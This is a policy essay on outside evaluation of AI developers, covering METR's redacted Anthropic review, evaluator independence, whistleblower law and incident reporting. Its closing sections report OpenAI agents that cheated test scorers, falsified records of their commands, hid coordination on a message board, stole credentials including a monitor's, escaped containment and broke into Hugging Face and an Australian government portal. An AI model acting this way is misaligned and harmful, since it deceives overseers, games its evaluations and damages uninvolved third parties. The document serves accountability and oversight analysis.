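Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. The data come mostly from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work.

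METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic then used its right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations.

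The redactions therefore made METR's answer much harder for the public to challenge, though they didn't change it. Readers can examine the index and dispute the 1.9 figure, but METR relied more on other evidence that readers can't see. For example, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop the acceleration. That finding is the main reason to expect research to speed up further.

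Readers still have good reasons to take the conclusion seriously. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had affected its findings, and it did so. Anthropic has also said that it broadly agrees with the report, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a company selling shares can benefit if investors believe its technology is improving quickly.

Because METR could read both the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report, it also exposed how much of the company's uncertainty the public version left out. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly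 two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The chair of the British House of Commons committee that covers business and science then wrote to Anthropic on November 27, seeking the evidence. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

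Anthropic's argument is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but a much weaker reason to keep it from everyone in government. The UK AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic on the safety of its models and could check METR's reasoning in private, even if a parliamentary committee is not the right body to hold commercial secrets. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

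### Who chooses, pays, licenses and dismisses the evaluator

An evaluator's independence depends on several relationships. An evaluator may take no money from a company and still rely on its goodwill.

AI companies usually choose their own outside evaluators. Anthropic selected METR, though Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a say in which outside reviewers the company uses. OpenAI selected all four of its evaluators, and it must also approve each member of Transluce's staff who will work in its offices. OpenAI can reject them over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These are legitimate grounds, but a company could use them as a pretext to keep out someone it finds difficult.

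Outside assessors differ in whether they take payment from the companies they assess. METR took none for its study of Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot. In 2025, OpenAI said that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. That condition keeps a company from directly paying for a favorable result, but an assessor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be agreeable. Some relationships involve more than fees. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it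 gains when Claude sells well.

Nobody licenses these evaluators, so METR has no licence to lose if its work is poor, though it could lose its access. The companies can end the arrangements, which is the strongest point in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), an essay written shortly after Anthropic made its pledge. SE Gyges argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, has too few staff, and is too close to the company. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of these people.

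METR has repeatedly published findings that Anthropic may not have welcomed, so the essay goes too far when it says that offering METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR criticized the August report, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected the company to revise the public version. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to do this. But METR's good conduct so far depends on its own character and on Anthropic's tolerance, and a company under more pressure might be less tolerant.

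Apollo Research has just accepted an arrangement of this kind, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the idea "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. No current arrangement obliges a company to change its plans in response to an evaluator's findings.

### What happened when auditors in Gujarat stopped working for polluters

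There is good experimental evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor, although it comes from factory pollution rather than AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to choose and pay outside auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports the results of a two-year experiment they conducted with the regulator.

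The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. They made several changes for the 233 plants in the treatment group and none for the control group.

1. The regulator's programme assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could no longer shop for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, higher than the usual market price.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
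4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors in the control group reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

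Auditors in the treatment group, whose income was no longer controlled by the plants they audited, were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Those plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction among the worst polluters. The researchers tested this change together with others, so they couldn't tell how much each contributed.

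The lesson about incentives probably carries over to AI, because a firm that audits AI companies for a living will also want to keep its clients. But copying the whole arrangement would be hard.

Gujarat's system for auditing industrial plants would be hard to apply to AI companies. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading in an afternoon and compare it with a legal limit, but an eleven-week study of Anthropic is much harder to repeat, and there is no agreed standard to judge it against. Assigning auditors at random requires them to be interchangeable, but few organisations can assess a frontier model and each has its own specialty. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, an evaluator that offends one of them loses access to a large part of its field. Gujarat's regulator could also punish polluters, which gave the plants a reason to care about honest readings, whereas a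 truthful report on an AI company may have no legal consequences.

Evaluators who refuse payment already avoid the problem that the experiment addressed most directly. But access can influence them somewhat as a fee would, since the company can withdraw it after an unwelcome report. A law could change this by guaranteeing access for qualified evaluators or by letting a public body assign them to companies. Companies could contribute to a common fund in proportion to their size, and a government institute could repeat a random sample of the tests. None of these measures requires a single safety score for a model.

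### Licensed private verifiers in California

In September 2026 California took up a different way of organising private checks in two measures, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 has the state designate "independent verification organisations", private bodies that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, called for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency that would take reports of misconduct by enrolled auditors.

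Designation fills one of the gaps in the embedded arrangements because the state decides who is qualified. In the 2017 model, California becomes the regulator behind the intermediary. But companies that can choose among several designated bodies may still pick the most lenient, as the plants in Gujarat did.

SB 813 resembles an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call "regulatory markets". In their proposal, a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents. It licenses private regulators, and companies have to buy the services of one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways to reach the outcome. The government checks whether they succeed and revokes the licences of those that don't.

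Hadfield and Clark argue that a private regulator can attract skilled staff by paying what AI researchers earn, and can change its methods in weeks, while the government still makes the political decision about how much risk is acceptable. Competition between regulators could also serve companies better than a single slow agency.

The main objection to private regulators is that the companies they regulate are also their customers, and may prefer a cheap, lenient regulator to a good one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring outcomes and revoking licences. That could work for common failures, such as errors in medical advice, where a bad regulator would soon have worse results than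 its rivals. It is much less convincing for catastrophes, because even a useless regulator may have a perfect record until the first disaster.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported California's approach. They may sincerely want outside checks, and both had already invited evaluators in. They also have commercial reasons to favor private verification. A certificate could reassure customers, and the first version of SB 813, in 2025, would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries. Such protection gives developers a reason to seek certification, but it also makes a lenient certifier more valuable to them, which increases the danger to everyone else.

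The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for companies that make software for other businesses, objected. It has long argued that outside AI audits shouldn't be required until there are settled standards to audit against. The slow work on European standards shows that this is a real problem. Without a standard, auditors may apply personal judgement, and two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. But auditors don't need a complete standard to check whether a company did what it said it did, or whether its public report matches its private one, and METR's most useful criticism of Anthropic was of this kind.

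### Auditing the auditors

Discussing the White House Accord, Avani Desai asked who would audit the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to do this, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The US Congress created that board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and the public learned that its auditor had approved misleading accounts. The board sets standards for accounting firms that audit listed companies, inspects samples of their work and can bar firms from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board and approves its rules.

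An equivalent for AI would accredit auditors, withdraw accreditation for bad work and update its standards faster than a legislature could, with the government giving final approval. The same paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between AI companies and auditors.

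The new body might only add another layer, and it would need experts, most of whom currently work for AI companies or for the evaluators it would supervise. But its job would be easier than the auditors' because it would not have to assess every model. Its inspectors could take a few finished audits each year, read the unredacted evidence and check whether the conclusions followed, much as the engineers in Gujarat remeasured a sample of chimneys.

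Companies could try a second outside review without waiting for a law. For example, Anthropic could let another qualified evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality rules, read the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report. That evaluator could then publish whether it agrees that Anthropic's research has roughly doubled in speed.

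## Researchers' freedom to test, publish and warn

Contracted evaluators mostly examine what a company agrees to show them. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reportedly gave them data from only one week of the operation, according to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026). Researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts, which the letter cites in arguing that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

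Researchers who have no contract with a company can choose their own questions, and the company's safety staff may notice problems before anyone outside does. Both can add to a formal audit, but the company can discourage both.

| | Safety employee | Academic | Independent tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Unreleased models, training records, internal debates | Public models, and sometimes free credits from the company | Public models, usually through an ordinary account |
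| Legal exposure | Dismissal, or a lawsuit for breach of confidentiality | Loss of the account, or a lawsuit for breaking its terms | Much the same, without a university's lawyers |
| Dependence | Salary, shares, future jobs in a small industry | Grants, computing credits, jobs for students | Rewards for finding flaws, continued use of the account |

### How companies can deter outside testing

Safety testing often looks like misuse. To find out whether a model will help someone make a pathogen, a tester has to ask it for that help, which most companies' terms of service forbid. The terms also tend to forbid getting around a model's safeguards, which many tests are designed to do.

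Companies that penalize researchers usually do so by closing their accounts. In 2023 the film artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney, an image generator, would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Southen and the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in IEEE Spectrum that Midjourney banned Southen after he posted his first results, and again after he opened a new account.

Even a sensible fix can discourage testing. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, it sometimes reproduced its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. According to 404 Media, OpenAI then began warning users that such requests might violate its terms. Anyone checking whether the flaw was gone therefore risked losing their account.

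Computer-misuse law adds a smaller but more frightening risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and companies can also sue under it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to access information do not break this law merely by using it for an improper purpose. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But it is unclear whether this policy covers testing a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice, and it does not stop companies from suing. A tester who opens a new account after a ban has a weaker defence, because the company has explicitly withdrawn permission.

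### Safe harbours and flaw reports

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish conduct that meets stated conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies make two such promises to people who test AI in the public interest. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits if they followed established practices for disclosing security flaws. A technical one would protect them from losing their accounts.

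The paper's most important condition is that the company should not alone decide who acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves. A promise on those terms would do little for a tester whose results embarrass the company. Companies reasonably worry that attackers would claim to be researchers, but they could let universities or another outside body vouch for testers in advance.

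Protecting researchers from punishment doesn't ensure that anyone acts on their findings. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a system for reporting flaws, modelled on the one software companies use for security holes. A tester could use it to report, for example, a phrasing that makes a model give dangerous laboratory advice.

1. The tester fills in a standard report, which describes the model version, the way to reproduce the flaw and the likely harm.
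2. The company receives it through a channel that accepts flaws of every kind, and protects the tester with a safe harbour.
3. A coordinating body passes the report to other developers and deployers whose systems may have the same flaw.

The coordinating body would be the most useful addition, because the same phrasing often gets past the guardrails on several companies' models. Without such a body, a tester who emails one developer leaves the others exposed. A good report also shows people how to misuse the models, so the coordinator would have to limit who sees the details.

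Some companies pay people to look for flaws in their AI systems, but only the kinds of flaws they want to know about. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered up to $25,000 in 2025 to people who could reliably defeat certain biology safeguards. OpenAI's participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Google launched a reward programme for AI flaws that October, but it excluded prompts that merely get a model to ignore its rules. The EU's code of practice goes further by banning retaliation, but the ban applies only to companies that signed the safety chapter.

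### What whistleblower laws protect

Employees face a different obstacle because they usually owe their employer confidentiality. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

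Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

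California and the EU have since extended protection to AI workers, and members of the US Congress have proposed doing the same. The table compares California's SB 53, the EU's Whistleblower Directive and the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

| | California: SB 53 | EU: Whistleblower Directive | US: the Grassley bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others, as well as relatives who could suffer retaliation | Current and former employees and contractors |
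| What they may disclose | Violations of SB 53, and specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Violations of federal law involving AI, poor responses to substantial and specific dangers, and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | An internal channel or a public authority, and in some cases the public | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague who can act |
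| Remedy | Damages, court orders and legal fees | Interim relief and compensation under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

SB 53's main weakness is its narrow definition of who may report a danger that breaks no law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that "covered employee" could include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An older California law protects other employees who report legal violations, including violations of SB 53. Neither law generally protects contractors, although companies often hire them to test models.

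SB 53 protects disclosures about risks that reach the law's threshold for a catastrophe, and it also protects employees who report that a company is breaking its own safety framework. Sayidali and colleagues slightly understate the law by leaving out the second protection. But they are right that the catastrophe threshold is far too high for warnings, because an employee who notices a danger early can rarely estimate how many people it might kill.

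The fine for retaliation under SB 53 is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a large developer, but employees' right to sue makes the remedy stronger. They need only show that their report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This burden of proof matters because employers nearly always give another reason. In January, for example, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she had objected to a product launch, and said that the two were unrelated. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes a lawsuit in which proof may also be at issue. The engineer says he had repeatedly raised concerns about the chatbot Grok.

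SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. A director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive that report.

The EU directive protects more kinds of people, but they must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken or will break EU law. This condition is easier to meet when a warning concerns the most capable models, because the AI Act requires their developers to mitigate systemic risks, and failing to deal with a serious danger may itself be a breach.

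Grassley's bill would protect warnings about lawful but dangerous conduct even when no catastrophe is involved, and a company could not use an arbitration agreement to remove that protection. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants to add court orders against retaliation and a right to warn the public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

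Warnings from insiders can also influence Congress. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely motivated senators from both parties to negotiate an AI safety bill.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

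OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that their dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations or link the dismissals to METR.

The researchers gave a quite different account in a joint letter on October 8 and in separate posts, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and she had asked the IT department to remove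 it. Balesni said the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. They also denied leaking concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model to The Information, a technology news site.

This does not establish who is right. Reading an executive's email could be a serious violation or an administrative mistake, and an employee can do an authorised job in an unauthorised way. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. OpenAI has not done so, and in November it named METR as one of its embedded evaluators.

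But the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, even if OpenAI was justified. Staff can't tell what they may safely say if they don't know which rule Korbak broke. OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing its rules for such conversations, without discussing the three cases.

### Whether the law protects talking to an evaluator

Suppose a safety employee believes her company's account of an incident leaves out a serious danger. She gives internal company records to METR without authorisation, and the company fires her.

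SB 53 probably would not protect her. She may well be a covered employee, and the danger may be grave enough, but METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. The older California law has the same limit, because it protects reports to government bodies and to people inside the company. She would have protection if the company dismissed her for taking the same concern to her manager or the attorney general.

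The EU directive allows a company to appoint an outsider to run its internal reporting channel. METR would count if a company appointed it to do this, but being an evaluator isn't enough. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for instance when there is an imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act, but a private message to METR is probably not a public disclosure.

Her best argument comes from Grassley's bill, which would protect a report to "another individual working for the employer" who she reasonably believes can investigate. A court might accept that this describes an evaluator the company invited in. But she would then be arguing that METR works for the company, and her case would be weaker the more independent the evaluator was.

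This gap matters because evaluators depend partly on what employees tell them, as METR did in its study of Anthropic. A legislature could close much of it by adding qualified evaluators to the list of protected recipients, as long as the evaluators agree to keep legitimate secrets.

Companies have good reasons for confidentiality. A leaked method for defeating a biology filter could help an attacker, and executives who expect leaks may stop telling their safety staff anything important. These are strong reasons to restrict what employees publish, but much weaker reasons to restrict what they tell a regulator or an evaluator already bound to secrecy. Public disclosure should be a last resort, but the law should allow it when confidential channels fail, because the people in danger are usually outside the company and can't protect themselves from a risk they don't know about.

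A company might respond to such a law by inviting fewer evaluators, which is a real cost while access remains voluntary.

### Money, jobs and access

Researchers may also keep quiet without anyone threatening them. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) studied computer science faculty at four leading North American universities in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The prospect of a job in industry may have a similar influence. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. A doctoral student who plans to apply to OpenAI has a reason to avoid writing a harsh paper about it.

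These figures show that researchers depend on industry, but not that this dependence changes their conclusions. Medicine has better evidence of such an effect. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies with company sponsorship were 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions than other studies, and the usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference. AI research may have a similar bias, but the comparison is imperfect because drug companies often sponsor trials of their own products, while many AI grants support general research.

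Working for a company doesn't always make people loyal to it, as Kokotajlo showed. Companies also have the best computers and the newest models, so some important questions would go unstudied if researchers couldn't accept their money or credits. Journals could instead require authors to disclose free model access and recent job offers as well as grants. Public funders could pay for tests that companies would rather not support.

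## Reporting incidents to governments

Employees and outside testers can choose whether to raise an alarm, but an incident-reporting law requires a company to tell a government body by a deadline if a certain kind of event happens. The law's definition of that event therefore determines what the company must report.

An incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to actual harm. A hazard is a situation that could plausibly lead to harm, such as a test environment with a gap in its network controls. A near miss is an event in which harm almost happens, such as when an agent gets through that gap but an engineer shuts it down before it reaches anyone else's computers. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor that sorts events into incidents and hazards. Its *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the July break-in as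 an incident because a malfunction during testing led directly to an attack on another company's infrastructure. The laws that require companies to report use much narrower definitions.

### Why one definition serves three purposes badly

Governments want incident reports for emergency response, learning and enforcement. An emergency office needs to hear about a serious danger within hours, even if the company knows little about it yet. Engineers at other companies learn most from a detailed account of causes, which can take weeks to write, and they may learn as much from a near miss as from a disaster. A prosecutor needs a precise rule, so that a court can decide whether the company broke it.

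A definition of an incident broad enough for learning would send the emergency office too many minor reports, while one precise enough for prosecution would omit anything legislators had not foreseen. The purposes also interfere with one another, because a company that expects prosecutors to read its report will have lawyers write it. Policymakers tend to want one requirement to serve every purpose. The European Commission expects a single reporting duty for serious incidents with high-risk systems to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports a similar problem among researchers' proposals, describing their goals and design choices as different or even conflicting.

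### What companies must report, and when

The American state laws and the EU's rules for the most capable models differ most in what triggers a report.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE; Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model's deception of its developer that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Essentially the same | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental-rights duties; serious harm to property or the environment | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
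| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, from 2027 | "Without undue delay" | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent dangers, a suitable authority such as the police | State authorities | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same |
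| Internal use | Counts, if the model is large enough to be a frontier model | Essentially the same | Uncertain for a model that is not on the EU market | Equally uncertain |

California lawmakers narrowed the definition of a reportable incident before the law passed. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. This excluded most near misses.

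A California report can also be very short. It need only describe briefly and plainly what happened, and state when the incident occurred, why it meets the legal definition and whether the company was using the model internally. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, published with a set of proposed amendments to SB 53, points out that the act gives the emergency office no power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains, and the public gets an anonymised summary once a year. The office may pass a report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but not to another developer whose models might fail in the same way. The EU's confidentiality rules allow its regulators to share what they learn with American counterparts.

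### How OpenAI overlooked its own agents

Most of what the public knows about events inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in comes from OpenAI's own technical report, which describes a series of decisions by people who each saw part of the problem.

In May 2026, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal store that OpenAI had set up to supply them with software. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the store as a message board and agents accessing the internet without permission.

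On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy activity knocked the software store offline. The next day, responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the gaps it had found and told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. Tests resumed on July 7.

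The best chance to prevent the break-in probably came when OpenAI had evidence that its agents had taken over one of its own systems, but the company treated the matter as a software flaw to repair. Within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

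Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI asked the next day, as a worried customer, whether the intruders had taken any of OpenAI's data.

Another alarm went off on July 19, this time because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began shutting down the test about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted the company and realised that both companies were probably investigating the same intruders. OpenAI told the public about the incident on July 21. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

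OpenAI disclosed the incident within about a day of understanding what had happened. The long delay came earlier, in the eight weeks between the first observations in May and July 20. A shorter legal deadline would not have reduced that delay, because the deadline is counted from when a company discovers an incident. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It now plans to define which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate and who may decide to stop a test.

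### What the outside investigations found

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's statement, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning.

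Greenblatt (2026) recounts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some of the agents faced tasks they could not solve honestly. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of the cheating. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents deliberately falsified the record of what a command did, though these seemed to be easily noticed trials, and the agents rarely appeared to want to deceive people. An unreleased research model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly during the incident, did about 5%.

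The agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions of whether the safeguards were adequate, how far the intrusion went, and how well OpenAI investigated it. METR and Redwood did not check OpenAI's own report either. As a result, no independent party has published an assessment of the decisions on June 27 and July 7, the ones a regulator would most want to understand.

The UN General Assembly's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts, devoted its first brief to the case. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), names the factors as a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can control more capable agents. It found that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but was more worried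 that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. OpenAI's investigation offers some support for this concern. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training had sometimes rewarded agents for succeeding by unintended means.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical mystery about models. The timeline supports their objection, since staff saw the warning signs and let the tests continue. But better oversight would not explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had asked for. An adequate reporting law would need to collect information about both the company's oversight and the agents' behavior.

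### Would the law have required a report?

California officials said that the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The best argument for a duty to report relies on the deception category, because some agents falsified records that OpenAI might have used to monitor them. The company would then have had to decide whether this showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI thinks no developer can judge with confidence. It is also unclear whether the unreleased model was large enough to count as a frontier model. New York and Illinois will have shorter deadlines, but a 72-hour deadline would apply only to events that qualify for reporting.

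OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which later found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. LawAI explains why it is doubtful that the company had to report at all.

1. The Act's definition of a serious incident dates from a time when the draft covered only AI systems with a specific purpose. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models later and did not adapt the definition.
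2. Of the harms it lists, only "serious harm to property" plausibly fits. In this part of the Act, property seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.
3. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither text is binding. Their examples include a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target.
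4. The Act applies most clearly to models on the EU market. The model that did most of the damage was never meant for release, so the duty may have depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on July 9, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

LawAI argues that courts should read the duty in light of its purpose, which is to keep regulators informed of serious risks. This is sensible, and harder for OpenAI to reject because it signed the code. Still, whether a regulator learns about an attack by some 700 agents shouldn't depend on when a minor participant was released. OpenAI did not report an episode in May in which its agents flooded a public registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

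In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before emailing a general public inbox to notify the government. The government learned of the breach in September. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

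Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the Medicare breach injured anyone, so California's law would not apply. The breach may have been a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, which would have given OpenAI five days to report it, but OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office. Even a full report to the EU or California would not necessarily have reached the Australian government. The American and European laws specify which American or European authorities a company must inform, and none of the duties compared here requires it to inform the victim.

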